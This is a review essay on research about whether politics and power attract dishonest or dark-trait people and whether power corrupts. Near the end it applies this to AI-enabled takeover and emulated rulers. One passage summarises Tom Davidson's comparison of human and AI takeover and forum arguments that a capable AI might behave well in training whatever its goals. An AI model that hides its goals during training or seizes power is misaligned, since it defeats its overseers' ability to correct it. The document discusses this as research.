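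Other researchers prefer to measure honesty-humility, a personality dimension that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Low scores overlap strongly with the dark triad, but the scale also distinguishes unusually decent people from those who are merely not dark, which a dark triad questionnaire can't do. *Why Do They Run?* (Blais, Pruysers and Chen, 2019) measured both honesty-humility and the dark triad in Canada. Honesty-humility, extraversion and narcissism stood out as predictors of political ambition, and people with lower honesty-humility were more ambitious.

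### Getting onto the ballot

Many people who think about running for office never do, so van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025), in *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, asked about both ambition and candidacy in an online survey of 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Four statements measured honesty-humility on a scale from 1 to 7. The middle half of respondents scored between 4.5 and 6, and the table shows how the chance of each outcome varied across that range and the whole scale. The estimates control for other personality traits, age, sex, education, income and interest in politics.

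| Outcome | Change as honesty-humility rises from 4.5 to 6 | Chance at the lowest score | Chance at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | −6 points | 38% | 13% |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | −9 points | 65% | 29% |
| Says that someone asked them to run | −2 points | 14% | 6% |
| Has run for office | −3 points | 21% | 2% |

For comparison, women were 7 points less likely than men to have thought about running and 13 points less likely to feel qualified. Honesty-humility was significantly linked in every country to both having thought about running and having run.

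The change of 3 points for running is large in relative terms because few people have run for anything. A logistic curve (the type of model the researchers used) through the two end points gives a chance of about 5.6 percent for someone who scores 4.5 on honesty-humility and 3.0 percent for someone who scores 6. Both are fairly ordinary people, but the less honest one is almost twice as likely to have run. If scores follow a bell curve, people who have run score on average a little under half a standard deviation below the population, and the least honest 1 percent of people are about three times as common among them as in the population. These figures are close to those in the earlier table for a correlation of 0.18 and a pool of the most eager 1 percent.

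In theory, politics could attract both unusually selfish and unusually public-spirited people. Van de Wardt and colleagues cite some evidence for this from the United States, where more empathetic people are also more likely to run. They looked for the same pattern in their own data and did not find it. The chance of having run was highest among people with very low honesty-humility and kept falling as honesty-humility rose, though less steeply towards the top.

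People with lower honesty-humility were also more likely to report that someone had asked them to run, even though parties have good reasons to avoid dishonest candidates. Voters say they prefer politicians who are more honest and humble than themselves. Recruiters may think such people will cope better with political conflict, or they may notice whoever promotes themselves most. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. If self-promotion is the reason, waiting to be asked is poor evidence that a candidate is modest.

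Careless answers could have produced part of the result. Someone who clicks at random will average about 4 on a seven-point scale, well below the real average of 5.1 for honesty-humility, and may also claim to have run for office. Only 773 respondents said they had run, so one or two hundred false claims could create much of the link between running and low honesty-humility. Careless answers would also make candidates look less extraverted and less conscientious than they are, and the survey did find that extraverted and conscientious people were less likely to have run. Most other research links extraversion to political ambition. Van de Wardt and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the difference, which is that extraversion may matter less in local politics, where candidates get little public attention.

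Sendinc and Hatemi (2023), in *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?*, asked a large, nationally representative sample of Americans whether they were narcissists. People who rated themselves more narcissistic were more interested in political office and more likely to have run for it.

Asking people directly whether they are narcissists is more reasonable than it sounds, because someone who thinks very highly of themselves may see little wrong with it. A more serious problem is that a single question cannot distinguish the admiration side of narcissism from the more worrying rivalry side. People who have stood for election may also describe themselves as narcissists because opponents have called them that and they have come to agree.

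The best evidence in favour of candidates comes from Denmark, where Schumacher and Zettler (*House of Cards or West Wing?*, 2019) gave a personality questionnaire to 239 candidates for the national parliament and compared them with ordinary citizens. The candidates reported much higher honesty-humility. They also described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and as less emotional.

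This is the opposite of what van de Wardt and colleagues found, even among their Danish respondents. They suggest two explanations. Politicians may flatter themselves more in a survey of politicians than ordinary people do in an anonymous online survey. Or less honest people may be common in local politics but drop out, or lose their parties' support, before they reach the national parliament. Schumacher and Zettler found that more experienced politicians reported higher honesty-humility, which fits the second explanation. It also fits the first, if experience teaches politicians to give answers that make them look good. Only a study that followed the same people from local to national politics, or that measured honesty without asking about it, could show which explanation is right.

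### Comparing winners with losers

Elections let voters reject bad candidates. In *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) tested whether they do by surveying 1,632 candidates soon after six German state elections. The candidates rated how much they agreed with six statements, including that it is wise to keep track of information to use against people later, and that people who mess with them always regret it.

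The average was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is below the midpoint of 3. Maier and colleagues compare this with German students, whose average on other questionnaires about dark traits was 0.5 to 0.7 points lower. That gap is large, but the questions differed, and politicians could agree with some of the statements for innocent reasons. For example, almost anyone trying to win an election could endorse "I want my rivals to fail".

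The comparison between winners and losers is more informative because both groups answered the same questions. After adjusting for age, sex, ideology and incumbency, the researchers found that elected candidates scored 0.13 points lower than those who lost, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference disappeared when they also adjusted for basic personality traits, and they conclude that dark candidates are no more successful than others.

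However, the basic traits included honesty-humility and agreeableness, which correlated with the dark scale at −0.42 and −0.38, so holding them constant removes much of what voters might have been reacting to. The first comparison, in which the winners scored slightly lower on the dark scale, is a better guide to what kind of people end up in parliament. It is still weak evidence, because sitting members were less likely to answer the survey, and because German voters choose partly between parties, so many candidates win or lose for reasons unrelated to their character.

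Ideologically extreme candidates also scored slightly higher on dark traits. The predicted difference between a moderate and an extremist was less than a fifth of a point, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a party that rejected candidates with dark traits would still accept most of its extremists.

For the highest offices, researchers have to rely on other people's judgements. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated psychopathic traits in the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer, two of the paper's co-authors, had recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars to fill in a general personality questionnaire describing each president as he was in the five years before he took office. The researchers converted the answers into estimates of psychopathic traits with formulas from earlier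 studies.

| Trait | Gap between presidents and the norm, in standard deviations | Share of the norm group below the average president, on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance (boldness) | 0.42 | 66% |
| Core interpersonal and emotional features (guiltlessness, narcissism, glibness) | 0.74 | 77% |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.06 | 52% |
| Antisocial and impulsive lifestyle | 0.13 | 55% |

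Presidents stood out most on the first group of PCL-R traits and hardly at all on the second, which is a mild version of the profile that Althaus and Baumann fear most. Lilienfeld and colleagues find this pattern reassuring because the parts of psychopathy on which presidents were high do less damage to a person's own life than the parts on which they were ordinary, but guiltlessness is still bad for other people.

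The gap of 0.74 is probably too high. The questionnaire's norms come from a form meant for friends, relatives and others who know the person well, and they may judge more kindly than biographers. All the presidents were men, who tend to score higher than women on dark traits. The estimate of the core features also depends mainly on low agreeableness, so a stubborn and blunt president would score high without being callous. The experts often disagreed too, and two experts' ratings of the same president on these features correlated at only 0.31 on average.

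Even if the gap is real, dark traits may help only a little in reaching the White House. Suppose presidents are the top one in a million on whatever quality gets people there. People that far out on a bell curve average about 5 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.15 between that quality and callousness would produce a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That correlation is close to the one between narcissism and being seen as a leader, which is 0.16.

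Boldness seems to have helped presidents in office. Historians rated bolder presidents higher for persuading the public, handling crises and getting on with Congress, and boldness accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings of overall performance. The core callous features were unrelated to any of the ten ratings in the main survey of historians. Impulsive and antisocial presidents were not rated worse overall, but they were more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to tolerate unethical conduct by subordinates.

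### Testing honesty with dice

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's descriptions of themselves or experts' opinions of famous men. Economists can measure dishonest behaviour by asking people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paying them more for higher numbers. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular report is a lie, but they know what honest reports would average.

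In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had 669 students in Bangalore, India, each roll a die 42 times and report the results, according to *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, an article from the IEA, a British think tank. An honest student's total would average 147 and reach 173 or more about once in a hundred attempts, so about seven of the students should have had totals that high. In fact, 34 percent did, or about 227 students.

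Students who had apparently cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want government jobs, according to the news site The College Fix. The effect was small. If 34 percent of all students were cheaters, they would make up only about 35 percent of those who wanted government jobs. Students who wanted these jobs also tended to be less generous, as measured by other tasks.

Hanna and Wang also gave the dice task to civil servants, to check whether cheating on it was related to misconduct at work. Those who cheated were more likely to behave corruptly in their jobs. However, questions about attitudes to corruption and a game that was openly about corruption did not consistently predict which students wanted government work. This is a reason to doubt studies that rely on self-description, since people may answer carefully when they can see what a test is about. Hanna and Wang also found that choosing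 the ablest applicants, as an exam might do, would not change the average honesty of those selected.

In Denmark, by contrast, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that students who were more honest in a dice game were more likely to want public-sector careers. Dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The researchers concluded that higher public-sector pay would attract more dishonest candidates there.

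The theory of political selection predicts this contrast if officials have more chances to take bribes in one country than in the other. Denmark has very little corruption, so a government job there offers a dishonest person only a salary, and a private employer may pay more. Comparing two countries cannot prove that corruption causes the difference, because India and Denmark differ in many other ways, including how secure and prestigious government jobs are. The contrast does rule out any general claim that public power attracts dishonest people. Both studies are about public service jobs, though, and most civil servants never have to win an election.

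Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting Preferences for Truth-Telling in a Survey of Politicians*, ran a similar test on elected politicians. They surveyed 816 Spanish mayors, asked how much they would like a detailed report of the results, and then told them to flip a coin to decide whether they would get it. Significantly more than half of the mayors reported the winning side, so a good number must have lied, even though the prize was only a report. Members of the two largest parties lied more than other mayors. Men and women were equally likely to lie.

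Mayors who reported losing the coin flip were less likely to win re-election. These mayors were almost certainly honest, since nobody had a reason to pretend to lose, whereas those who reported winning included both liars and mayors who had really won. Because some of the reported winners were honest, the true difference between honest and dishonest mayors may be larger than the one observed. Janezic and Gallego suggest that dishonesty may help politicians stay in office, but mayors in the large parties might also lie more and have safer seats for unrelated reasons. Either way, elections in Spain did not remove the liars, which is less encouraging than the German finding that winners had slightly less dark personalities than losers.

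### Able politicians and better invitations

The strongest evidence that politics can attract good people concerns ability. A 2017 study by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues covered every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden. It used the intelligence and leadership scores that men had received at military enlistment as teenagers, long before most of them entered politics. Politicians scored clearly higher than the population they represented.

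Swedish politicians also did better than their own siblings, so coming from a privileged family can't alone explain their ability. Their parents' incomes and occupations were spread remarkably evenly across society. Sweden therefore gets able politicians without choosing them mainly from its elite.

The enlistment tests did not measure honesty, and dishonest people are more dangerous when they are able. Hanna and Wang's result suggests that selecting for ability has little effect on how honest the selected people are.

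Even within one country, the way political office is described can affect who stands for it. In an experiment in Pakistan, Gulzar and Khan (2025), in *Good Politicians*, varied how they described local office to ordinary villagers before an election. They told some villagers that holding office is a way to help other people, and told others that it brings respect and status.

People who heard a message about helping others were more likely to stand for office, and to win, than those who heard one about status. The policies that followed were also closer to what citizens wanted. Because Gulzar and Khan assigned the messages at random, the villages should otherwise have differed only by chance, which makes the result stronger evidence of cause and effect than any personality survey. They did not show that the new candidates were less narcissistic or more honest, but they did observe how politicians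 acted in office, which researchers use personality studies to try to predict.

An appeal to service worked better than an appeal to status only when people heard it in a public meeting, not in private. Gulzar and Khan conclude that the messages worked through social influence rather than by telling people something new about the job. A villager who comes forward after a public appeal to help others has in effect promised the neighbours to do so. Recruiters who approach candidates confidentially would lose this influence.

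### What an offer of vast power would resemble

Nobody has yet invited applications for a position of vast, lightly supervised power, so any comparison with these cases is an inference. Such a position would probably resemble a government post in India more than one in Denmark. Selection in Denmark seems to favour honest people because public posts there offer few opportunities for private gain. A person with enormous capability and little supervision would have many such opportunities and would be hard to remove.

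Greater power does not by itself worsen the pool of candidates, because someone who wants to cure diseases has as much reason to want great capability as someone who wants to be rich. In the earlier illustration of Nannicini's ratio, private gains were worth 50 to bad people, public service was worth 100 to good people, and both groups valued the pay at 100. If greater capability multiplied both the private gains and the value of public service by ten, the office would be worth 600 to bad people and 1,100 to good people. The ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, so the pool would improve.

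Weak supervision has a different effect, because it increases only the private gains. If it raised them from 500 to 2,000, the office would be worth 2,100 to bad people and 1,100 to good people, a ratio of 1.9. If 20 percent of the population were willing to abuse the office, those people would make up about 32 percent of applicants, compared with 12 percent under stricter supervision. These numbers are invented, and some bad people want things that no supervisor would count as private gain, such as fame. But the example suggests that supervision affects who applies as well as how the successful applicant behaves.

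Local politics has a second check that a secretive technology project might lack. In a small town, parties and voters have often known a candidate for years, and residents can see who volunteered and what they promised. A project that privately approached a few people and described the post as a chance to be first would be making an appeal to status similar to the one that worked less well in Pakistan.

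## Whether power attracts harmful people or makes people harmful

Weak supervision may attract worse candidates to a powerful post, but it may also make whoever gets the job behave worse. The adverse selection argument assumes that harmful people were already harmful before they gained power. If power itself makes people harmful, choosing candidates carefully would help less, because a decent person might become harmful once in charge.

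### Three explanations for misconduct

Suppose a survey found that mayors take bribes more often than other people do. The explanation could be selection, where people who want bribes run for mayor. It could be corruption, where honest people become mayors and years of deference make them less honest. Or it could be disclosure, where the mayors would always have taken a bribe but nobody offered them one until they held office. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of research on the subject, allows for both corruption and disclosure, since power can change people profoundly and can also free them to express what they are already like.

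Selection, corruption and disclosure all predict the same survey result, so comparing leaders with other people cannot distinguish between them. The Spanish mayors who lied about a coin flip may have been liars before they entered politics or may have picked up the habit there. The six chief executives in the fraud cases had shown no sign of such behaviour when young, which is slight evidence against selection but fits corruption and disclosure equally well.

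Random assignment removes selection. If an experimenter draws lots to decide who is in charge, the leaders should have the same average character as everyone else, so any systematic difference in conduct must come from their power. Corruption is harder to separate from disclosure, because a person who behaves worse after gaining power may have changed or may only have gained the opportunity to act on existing tendencies. Disclosure implies that power mainly affects people who already had harmful tendencies, while corruption could affect anyone. Researchers can look for this difference by measuring character before assigning power.

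### Handing out power at random

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 leaders from 478 business students in Switzerland for the first experiment in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Each leader divided money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's share, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's share by 60.

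Some leaders had more power, which meant three followers instead of one, a fourth option that gave the leader an extra 150 points while the followers lost 180, or both. Three followers split the same total loss that a single follower would bear, so followers lost 6 points in total for every 5 the leader took. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader took extra points at the followers' expense.

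| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were therefore twice as likely to exploit their followers as leaders with the least. But both changes also affected how tempting exploitation was. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, and with three followers, the same gain took only a third as much from each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were harming each person less.

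The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before the game, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. In each round, a leader with one follower could keep the default of 100 points for the leader and 70 for the follower, give each of them 90, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. A hundred points were worth $2.

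After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers. After ten rounds, the same leaders also received an option that paid them 250 points and left each follower 10. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original options throughout. This table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of each stage.

| Rounds | Leaders who gained power | Leaders who did not |
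|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 6 to 10 | 25% | 13% |
| 11 to 15 | 39% | 15% |

Many leaders broke a rule they had endorsed. Among leaders who had not named the selfish option as the responsible one, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. The stakes were fairly high for students, with leaders earning $59 on average.

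Selection cannot explain these results. Bendahan and colleagues call this corruption, but disclosure fits at least as well. Leaders whose power stayed the same got no worse over fifteen rounds, so being in charge did not by itself make them less honest. Leaders' behaviour changed most when a more lucrative option appeared. In the early rounds a selfish choice earned a leader an extra $1, and the new option earned an extra $3. A leader willing to give up $2 to avoid a guilty conscience would refuse the first and take the second without any change of character. Neither experiment later removed the extra power to see whether leaders went back to their earlier behaviour, which would have helped to distinguish corruption from disclosure.

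### Which people misuse power

Several weeks before the second experiment, the students filled in an honesty questionnaire. Leaders who scored higher made fewer selfish choices at the start, with a coefficient of −0.33. But extra power increased selfish choices about as much among honest leaders as among dishonest ones. This is evidence against simple disclosure, in which power would mainly affect dishonest people, but it is not strong evidence. Only 72 leaders gained power, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

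Bendahan and colleagues correctly conclude that honesty did not shield leaders from the effect of power. Honesty can still be useful in a leader, though. If power leads everyone to make roughly the same number of additional selfish choices, people who made fewer than others before gaining power will still make fewer than others afterward.

Testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva, did seem to matter. Extra power worsened conduct at every level of the hormone, but the effect was more than twice as large in leaders one standard deviation above the average as in those one standard deviation below it. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes another study that linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. These findings don't yet justify a screening test. The experiment's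 result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a model with many variables, and the researchers did not assign testosterone at random. Men in the experiment had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so a simple cut-off would mostly screen out men.

The best case that power reveals character comes from *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), which studied moral identity, or how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Power therefore seemed to amplify people's existing moral tendencies.

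Bendahan and colleagues cited this work when they predicted that honesty would protect leaders, but their own experiment did not support the prediction. Perhaps moral identity includes something that an honesty questionnaire doesn't measure. Also, DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of having power, whereas Bendahan's leaders actually controlled other people's money. People may find it easier to live up to their ideals when they feel powerful than when they have a chance to take money.

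Different kinds of power may also have different effects. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) reports an experiment that, like Bendahan's, varied the number of followers and the number of options. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, which looks like corruption. Having more options let leaders act in their own interest, which looks more like disclosure. Someone with vast technological power would have many followers and many options.

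### Famous findings that did not hold up

Much of the older evidence comes from experiments that asked people to remember or imagine having power. Bendahan and colleagues object that participants can guess what the researchers expect, and that imagining power is not the same as having it. Some of the best-known findings about power have also failed to replicate.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power over somebody were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people ignore other points of view. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated the experiment at about twenty universities, found no effect. A 2010 study reported that holding an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raised testosterone and made people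 take more risks. When another team tried this with 200 people in 2015, the poses made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormone levels or behaviour.

These failures weaken a popular account in which power corrupts by blinding people to how others see things. They are also a reason to wait for further studies before relying on the testosterone finding. They do not directly affect the experiments with real money.

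### How much better candidates would help

Suppose that 20 percent of candidates would abuse power from their first day, and that a screening test reduces this to 10 percent. If power corrupts nobody else, the test halves the share of people who abuse power. If power also corrupts half of the decent candidates, that share falls only from 60 to 55 percent, because half of the decent people who replace the rejected candidates are corrupted too.

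The first Swiss experiment suggests that the second case is plausible. The share of exploitative leaders rose from 39 percent with the least power to 78 percent with the most, so at least 64 percent of those who would behave well with the least power would behave badly with the most. The experiment was a game designed to tempt people, with nobody watching and no penalty, so the share would probably be lower in a properly supervised job. But the result suggests that limiting what leaders can do may achieve more than choosing better ones.

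If disclosure is the main process, screening can work well, but a clean record means little if the candidate has never had a chance to misuse power. Recruiters can learn more from how the candidate treated people who could not easily answer back, which is another reason to ask former subordinates.

*Breaking the Cycle of Trauma and Tyranny*, an admiring response to Althaus and Baumann written five years after their essay, argues that there are many places to intervene besides screening for extreme traits. It takes a developmental view of authoritarian leaders and describes a cycle that people could interrupt at four points. If it is right, how rulers use power today affects what sort of people seek it in the next generation, and tests of adults come late in that cycle.

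### How much one ruler matters

The remaining premise is that vast capability makes harmful traits much more harmful. No one can test this directly, but economists have tested the related claim that who is in charge matters more when fewer institutions restrain them.

Leaders often lose office for reasons connected with the economy, which makes it hard to isolate their effect on growth. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with economic conditions. They found 57 cases between 1945 and 2000, and compared the change in each country's growth from the years before the death to the years after with the normal variation in its growth.

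Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after a change of leader by more than chance would explain. They estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 16 percent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. They found this effect in autocracies, especially where no party or legislature could challenge the ruler, but not in democracies.

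The study supports the premise only in part. Economic growth reflects a leader's competence and policies at least as much as their character, and an economy can grow quickly under a cruel ruler. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after a leader's death, though they could have missed a change because wars are rare. The finding on growth also applies to good leaders, so an unrestrained ruler with sound judgement could do an unusual amount of good.

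Economists also dispute the contrast between autocracies and democracies. Only 22 of the leaders who died were democrats, so the study could have missed a moderate effect among them. Using a different method, Easterly and Pennings found in *Shrinking dictators* that leaders matter at least as much in democracies. They argue that growth in autocracies fluctuates so much that growth during an autocrat's years in office is weak evidence of what the autocrat contributed.

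Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached the same conclusion as Jones and Olken using a different method. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping the length of each term. Growth matched the real terms better than the shuffled ones, and more so in autocracies. Using the same method, they found little evidence that chief executives affect how their companies perform. Executives answer to boards, customers and competitors, so constraints may again limit how much one person matters. This does not show that a bad executive is harmless, because company performance does not measure how staff are treated.

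### Fanatics with power

Since 2020 David Althaus has widened his concern from malevolent people to fanatical ones. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, he argues that some people's values might remain incompatible with a good future even after long reflection. Religious or political fanatics, for example, might use advanced AI to make the world fit their beliefs instead of correcting those beliefs.

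*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical groups and governments, and less than 3 percent to democracies.

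The essay acknowledges that its writers are not historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. Most of the killing took place under governments that were both fanatical and totalitarian, so the figures cannot show how much of it was due to belief and how much to the lack of any restraint. But they suggest that looking for callous people would miss much of the danger. The essay describes many leaders of fanatical movements as malignant narcissists, but says their followers are often ordinary people seeking meaning and certainty.

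In its survey of 1,084 people in several countries, between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. The same people also said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19 and 25 percent gave all three answers.

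Careless clicking could explain some of these answers, but it would seldom produce all three. Endorsing eternal torment in a survey has no consequences, and most of these people would presumably hesitate if they could really inflict it. But at a rate of 12 percent, a random group of ten people has a 72 percent chance of including at least one who holds this view. People hold such convictions before they gain any power, so power would reveal them.

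### Who would seize power with advanced AI

The researcher Tom Davidson applies the idea of selection to an extreme case in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), which Forethought later published in revised form. He asks whether a person taking over the world with the help of AI would be worse than an AI system doing so on its own account.

Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, whereas human evolution often favoured selfishness. But an AI or a person who seizes power will not be typical. If an AI seizes power, its developers have probably failed, at least in part, to give it good values and make it accept control. A person who seizes power must have been willing to override everyone else, and Davidson thinks such a person is more likely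 to have dark triad traits. He also considers vengefulness and sadism less likely in an AI than in a person. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

How strong such a person's dark traits would be depends on how closely each trait correlates with willingness to seize power. Suppose the correlation for callousness were 0.3, about what Mahadevan and Jordan found between rivalry and wanting status. If both traits follow a bell curve, the most willing person in a million would then be more callous, on average, than about 93 percent of people. For that average to reach the top 1 percent, the correlation would have to be about 0.47. Narcissism correlates with wanting status slightly more strongly than that, but the hostile traits correlate with it much less. Davidson's prediction is therefore more likely to be right about narcissism than about cruelty, if wanting status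 is a good guide to willingness to seize power.

Davidson says that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. The same is true of people, which weakens his case against human beings. Someone with ordinary feelings about other people might seize power because they are convinced that a rival would do worse. Technology could also change which traits are selected for. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre and intimidate many people, but a takeover with AI might depend more on technical foresight, which has no obvious link to callousness.

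Davidson also raises an objection to the third premise. People with dark traits often hurt others to get ahead, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to do so. Vast power might therefore reduce harm from ambition, but not harm from sadism or revenge.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed with Davidson mostly about AI. Several argued that a capable system would behave well during training whatever its goals were, so its behavior there would be weak evidence of what it would do with power. Davidson concedes that developers will increasingly train AI systems to complete tasks, which does less to make them kind. Another commenter thought that an AI was far more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that, and that people would survive a terrible human ruler and might one day recover.

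Others answered that no one has ever had enough power to test this. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation and tried to protect his inner circle. A ruler who could replace everybody with machines would not need their cooperation. One commenter replied that people, including tyrants, want love, admiration or fear from other human beings, and would not accept a substitute from a machine. The response was that AI companions might be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. No evidence settles this dispute, but much of the third premise depends on it, because needing other people has restrained every ruler so far.

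### From the laboratory to an emulated ruler

Students who control a few dollars for an hour or two are a poor model for an emulated person with vast capability. Dictators are a better model, but they grew old and depended on officials and soldiers, and an emulation might do neither. Extrapolating from either group to emulations is conjecture, and it is unclear whether doing so overstates or understates the danger.

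Power might corrupt an emulation more than it does the students in experiments. If corruption takes years, no experiment so far has lasted long enough to detect it. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through ten years in power in less than four days, so its character could change a great deal before anyone outside noticed. Its closest advisers might also be copies of itself, who would be inclined to agree with it.

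On the other hand, the student leaders in the Swiss experiments were anonymous and faced no punishment. Somebody else may control the hardware an emulation runs on, at least at first, and could record what it does and switch it off. The students also had an obvious use for the money, while an emulation that already had everything it wanted would gain little by taking more.

Emulation would allow a test that nobody can run on a living ruler. If the operators had saved a copy of the person from before their rise to power, they could give that copy and the current ruler the same decisions. If the ruler chose worse than the copy, power would have changed the person, whereas equally bad choices would mean the fault was there from the start. The operators could also put a copy in a simulated position of power before giving the original a real one, although a clever candidate might suspect a test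 and behave better than usual. Either test would have to take place while the operators still controlled the hardware, since a harmful ruler would have reason to delete the old copy.

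## Who would volunteer to have their brain emulated

Operators could compare a ruler with a saved copy only if someone had first agreed to be scanned. No one has ever had the chance to volunteer for brain emulation, so the evidence comes from asking people what they think of the idea and from people who volunteer for other risky or unpleasant things.

### Judging a scientist who uploads himself

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested the worry most directly in *The dark path to eternal life*. They surveyed 1,007 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a dark triad questionnaire and rated how disgusting they found various things, such as hearing two strangers having sex. They also judged twelve moral dilemmas, most of which involved harming one person to save others. In one, a parent hiding from soldiers can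 save a cellar full of villagers only by smothering their own crying baby. People who found such acts acceptable scored high on utilitarian judgement.

Everyone then read a story set in 2050. Henry Willington, a former neuroscience professor, wants to be the first person to transfer a mind to a computer. Permits for human experiments would take a long time, and he is confident that his method is safe, so he experiments on himself without them. Tiny machines replace his brain cells one at a time while a computer takes over each cell's work. At the end, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer.

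Participants then answered nine questions about how moral, acceptable and appealing Henry's decision was, whether it made them angry, whether he deserved punishment and whether the law should forbid what he did. They were not asked whether they would do the same.

The table shows how approval of Henry's decision correlated with other answers. The figures for meaning in life come from *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a second paper about the same 1,007 people.

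| Trait or attitude | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |
| Utilitarian judgement | 0.26 |
| Feeling that one's life matters | −0.19 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Feeling that one's life makes sense | −0.09 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Feeling that one's life has a purpose | −0.08 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

Machiavellian people approved of brain emulation more than others. If approval decided who volunteered, the most Machiavellian 1 percent of people would be about three times overrepresented among the 1 percent who approved most. But people who doubt that their lives matter would be just as overrepresented, and people who are not easily disgusted would be even more so.

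Surprisingly, narcissism had no link with approval of uploading, even though it is the dark trait most closely linked to wanting status and several surveys connect it with political ambition. The people who approve of uploading do not seem to be the same people who want to be in charge.

### How the Machiavellian result came about

Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They predicted that psychopathy would be associated with approval, and in the registered model it was, but weakly. They then removed a different link, between disgust at germs and utilitarian judgement, because it was not statistically significant. This made the link between psychopathy and approval non-significant too. They replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, found that the new model fitted the data better, and made it their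 main result.

The body of the paper describes this analysis as exploratory, but the abstract attributes the Machiavellianism finding to a preregistered model. Someone who reads only the abstract will think the researchers predicted this result. They had predicted it for a related trait, but did not find it there.

The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study tested three dark traits instead of one. With a sample this large, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.24. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people are too impulsive to care about a technology whose benefits come slowly, while Machiavellians plan ahead. This explanation is reasonable but less well supported than the correlation, because they thought of it after seeing the data.

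The published correlations also show why the psychopathy result was fragile. Among people with the same levels of sexual disgust and utilitarian judgement, each extra standard deviation of psychopathy goes with only about 0.06 standard deviations more approval, compared with about 0.12 for Machiavellianism. The unadjusted correlations are still the better guide to the make-up of a pool of volunteers, though.

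A more serious problem is that Henry skips the permits because they would slow him down, and two of the nine questions are about punishment and the law. Machiavellian people may have approved of his impatience with the authorities and had no particular view on brain emulation. A second version of the story, in which Henry waits for his permits, would have separated approval of rule-breaking from approval of brain emulation.

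The story also leaves out nearly everything that makes emulation frightening. Henry does not run at a thousand times human speed, copy himself or gain control over anybody. Laakasuo and colleagues write that Machiavellians might see emulation as a way to control others, but participants would have had to imagine that themselves.

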